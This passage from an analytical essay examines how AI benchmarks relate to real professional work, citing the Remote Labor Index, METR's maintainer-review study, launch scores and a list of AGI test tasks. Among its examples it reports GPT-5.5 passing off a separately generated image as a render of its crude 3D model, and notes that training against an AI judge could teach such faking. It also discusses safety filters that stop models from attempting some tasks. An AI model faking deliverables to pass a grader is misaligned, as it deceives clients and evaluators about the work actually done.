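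A model that averages 82% can also be much further from doing the work than that score suggests. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.82, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14). At 0.65 the figure is about 1%, and at 0.98 it is about 82%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same piece of work, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the calculation suggests that a model can improve for a long time while finishing almost nothing to a professional standard, and then quite suddenly finish a great deal.

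### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives their combined price as $144,000, an average of $600. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another supplied a voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

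Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5 is older than Astra and Fable 5.2, so the July figure probably understates what AI can do at the end of the year. People still quote the 2025 figure, as a reader did in a November comment under the post by Hong and colleagues.

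The rise is partly due to the testers improving the harness. Each model now gets a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published scores for the older models with this setup, so it's unknown how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the harness. The new setup seems a fairer test of what a model could do for a client.

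The testers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the index much cheaper to run. They calibrated it on four older systems, where it and the human evaluators both passed about 3% of projects. On the newer models it passed far too many, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

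In one project given to GPT-5.5, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to notice that the picture wasn't made from the model, and AI agents are still weak at using such programs. A benchmark maker who insisted on cheap grading would have had to leave this project out or accept the fake picture.

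On this index, AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a human needed for a project increases. So the shortness of benchmark tasks may matter less than their clear instructions and easy grading, at least for work this varied.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Coding tests grade a fix automatically, but in real projects a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two judgments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

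Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted every score for the noise:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI fixes accepted ÷ 0.68

A model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50% after the adjustment. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but not when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

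Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which is consistent with auditors' later discovery of weak tests in SWE-bench. Others worked but ignored the project's conventions or were needlessly long. METR doesn't treat these rejections as evidence of a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR also thought that better instructions might fix many of the style problems.

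OpenAI has since given the model Astra instructions of that kind for FrontierCode, another coding test. It told Astra to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set. The launch post doesn't include a score without these instructions, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we don't know how large the gap is for current models. People who use the newer models are often enthusiastic about them. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens through it on practical jobs. It concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". This is one group's impression, with no comparison group, but it covers the kind of untidy task that tests tend to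 leave out.

### Astra's scores on office work

OpenAI's launch tables include three tests that come closer to office work than grid games do.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in ordinary desktop software, which the model operates itself | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks from a wide range of occupations | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work (the launch post does not describe the tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

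Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, which would matter more to most employers than a seven-point difference in score.

Astra's score on AutomationBench was more than double Sol's. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Skill gained this way still counts under OpenAI's definition of AGI, but the score is weaker evidence about occupations that OpenAI didn't train for.

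Testers can also choose tasks because models fail at them. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. It left out government and real estate, where it expects the most expensive models to matter less. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Neither 19.3% on tasks chosen for their difficulty nor 97.6% on FrontierMath measures the share of all work that AI can do.

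GDPx also ranks the two models in the opposite order from Epoch AI's work study. The three-point difference is within the margin of error for 206 tasks, so GDPx hardly contradicts the study, but the result makes it harder to say that either model is better at work overall.

### Taste, memory, perception and physical tasks

The business professor Ethan Mollick gave Fable 5.2 open-ended assignments before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that people can do on a computer, and describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" that. The model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console on the first try, without public instructions. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and wrote a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students.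 He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

He also had it recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was good, and neither Mollick nor other AI models found major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without checking what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them on its own. This resembles the experiment in which Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery.

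There is less evidence on memory. Astra can now keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work, even after the conversation has grown too long for it to read at once. This should help it remember why a fix failed last week. But a bookkeeper who has processed 500 invoices also gets quicker and makes fewer mistakes, without needing notes. Epoch AI's study, the Remote Labor Index and METR's study can't detect this kind of improvement, because they treat each task as a separate job. Few tests have measured how much a current model improves over weeks in one workplace.

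Simple perception has improved quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. On a test of reading printed string quartets, where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol 0.19. In July the Center for AI Safety listed transcribing music and testing a real-time video game as jobs that professionals could do quickly but AI still couldn't do. It was describing models older than Astra, but reading a printed score is different from writing down music by ear, so Astra's quartet score doesn't settle whether AI can now transcribe music.

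None of these tests involves physical work, and OpenAI's launch tables don't include any either. Mollick deliberately excludes it from his definition, but OpenAI's definition covers "economically valuable work", which presumably includes nursing, plumbing and cooking. Someone who claims AGI under OpenAI's definition needs either evidence about robots or an argument that a system can meet the "most" requirement without them.

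### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to avoid arguments about definitions by writing down ten tasks. They published the list at the end of 2024 as a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, with eight successes as the threshold. An AI system would have to:

- follow a new film, and discuss its plot and characters without inventing anything
- do the same with a new novel
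- write short biographies without made-up facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms
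- make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms

AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of major results, so the proof task appears to be met or nearly met. The video-game task is also nearly met. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra can play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Astra wins 35% of its runs at the hardest setting. But the task covers "almost any" game, including fast ones, for which the evidence is weaker. The Navier–Stokes proof has a good claim to be a discovery of Nobel calibre, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a judge would want to know how much people helped.

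It is harder to say that AI has met the coding task, for which the bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs. In the DeepSWE audit, over 40% of the passing solutions from earlier models were wrong. Current models can probably complete the film, novel, biography and legal tasks sometimes, but showing that they can do so reliably would take many carefully graded attempts. The book and screenplay tasks depend on taste, and Mollick still found Fable 5.2's taste uneven. If AI fails at both, it must succeed at all eight others to reach the threshold.

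People often object that sceptics redraw such lists whenever AI improves. In 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks. The 2024 list keeps four of them, drops cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and adds six others, including all the prize-winning work. Dropping the cooking task made the list easier for a system without a body, but the prize-winning work made it harder. Hardly any generally intelligent people could win a Pulitzer, so failing that task would be poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

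The objection is weaker against a list with a date and a threshold, because anyone can hold its makers to it. Adding new tasks is reasonable, and both ARC Prize and Google DeepMind do it openly. Adding them becomes unfair when a critic presents one task as the mark of real intelligence, then moves on to another when AI succeeds at it, without changing his mind.

### From a failed task to a limit

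When a model fails a task, there are usually possible explanations other than a lack of ability. The harness may have hidden something the model needed, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. The budget may have been too small, or the instructions incomplete. The developer may not have trained the model on anything similar. A lasting inability becomes a good explanation only after a tester has addressed these possibilities.

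Changing one thing while keeping the rest fixed can separate the possible reasons for a model's failure. If the same model succeeds with a better harness, the old harness was at least part of the problem. If it succeeds with ten times the budget, the limit was cost, which may still matter a lot to an employer. If it succeeds after training on a few hundred similar tasks, it lacked the skill but could acquire it, which would count against it more under ARC Prize's definition than under OpenAI's. Outsiders can run the first two experiments on commercial models, but the third usually requires the developer's help.

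Real comparisons seldom keep everything else fixed. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports that the newer model solved 71% of 26 coding tasks at the first attempt, up from 53%, while mid-run terminal failures nearly disappeared. Many of the older model's failures may therefore have had little to do with its ability to program. But the model changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would repeat the Fable 5.1 runs in which the terminal failed, using a more stable terminal, and count how many succeed.

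Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. Kan and colleagues explain that safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowers their scores. Their second ranking leaves out these fields but also switches to partial credit for law and finance, so comparing the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. Both rankings are useful, because a refusal leaves a customer without help but isn't evidence that the model couldn't have done the task.

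Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes 10% of a set of projects:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **No critic** | 10% | 11% |
| **With critic** | 12% | 30% |

Raising only the budget would add one point to the score, and adding only the critic would add two. A tester who tried just one of these changes might conclude that the model had reached its limit, although the two together triple its score. Something like this may happen on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that worker agents rate their own output too highly, and that adding a critic lets extra spending improve their work.

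Mollick couldn't decide whether the dull Auden website showed a difference in taste, poor instructions or a weakness in the model. One could find out by giving the same short request to several human web designers. If they also produced fifteen weeks of tests, the request was at fault. If most of them made something enjoyable without being asked, the model lacks a kind of judgment that web designers normally have. Even then, repeated failures by Fable 5.2 in November 2026 would not prove that a later model will fail too.

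### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast.

This gap plausibly comes from how models are trained. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can tell good answers from bad ones, and a proof checker or a set of tests can do this millions of times with little compute. For a bathroom design, they would need something like the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, and a model trained to score well with that judge might learn to fake the picture. Epoch AI's results fit this account, since the leading models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on designing experiments and interpreting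 the results.

Some gaps, however, have closed within months. In half a year, frontier models went from struggling to beat the original Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed in about the same time. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect fast progress on games, because a game has a clear winner. Progress on open-ended work is better evidence against their view, and there has been a good deal of it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. In Epoch AI's study, the Claude models went from 65% to 82% between October and November.

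Both can be true, because a gap can grow while AI improves at both kinds of task. If success on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 95% while success on open-ended ones rises from 3% to 16%, the gap grows from 47 points to 79, even though the open-ended score has risen about fivefold. The gap can hardly grow further after that, because the checkable score is near its maximum. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks of each kind are, and nobody has a common scale for the difficulty of writing a proof and writing an advertisement.

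Models also fall well short of the best humans on some tasks with checkable answers. On the hardest setting of the original Slay the Spire, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of its runs and Astra 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

Progress on open-ended work is harder to track. The title of METR's November update begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI could help by continuing to score the tasks it retires. If people graded a fixed list of tasks against the same requirements each time, the results would show whether performance on open-ended work is catching up, and successes would still be counted.
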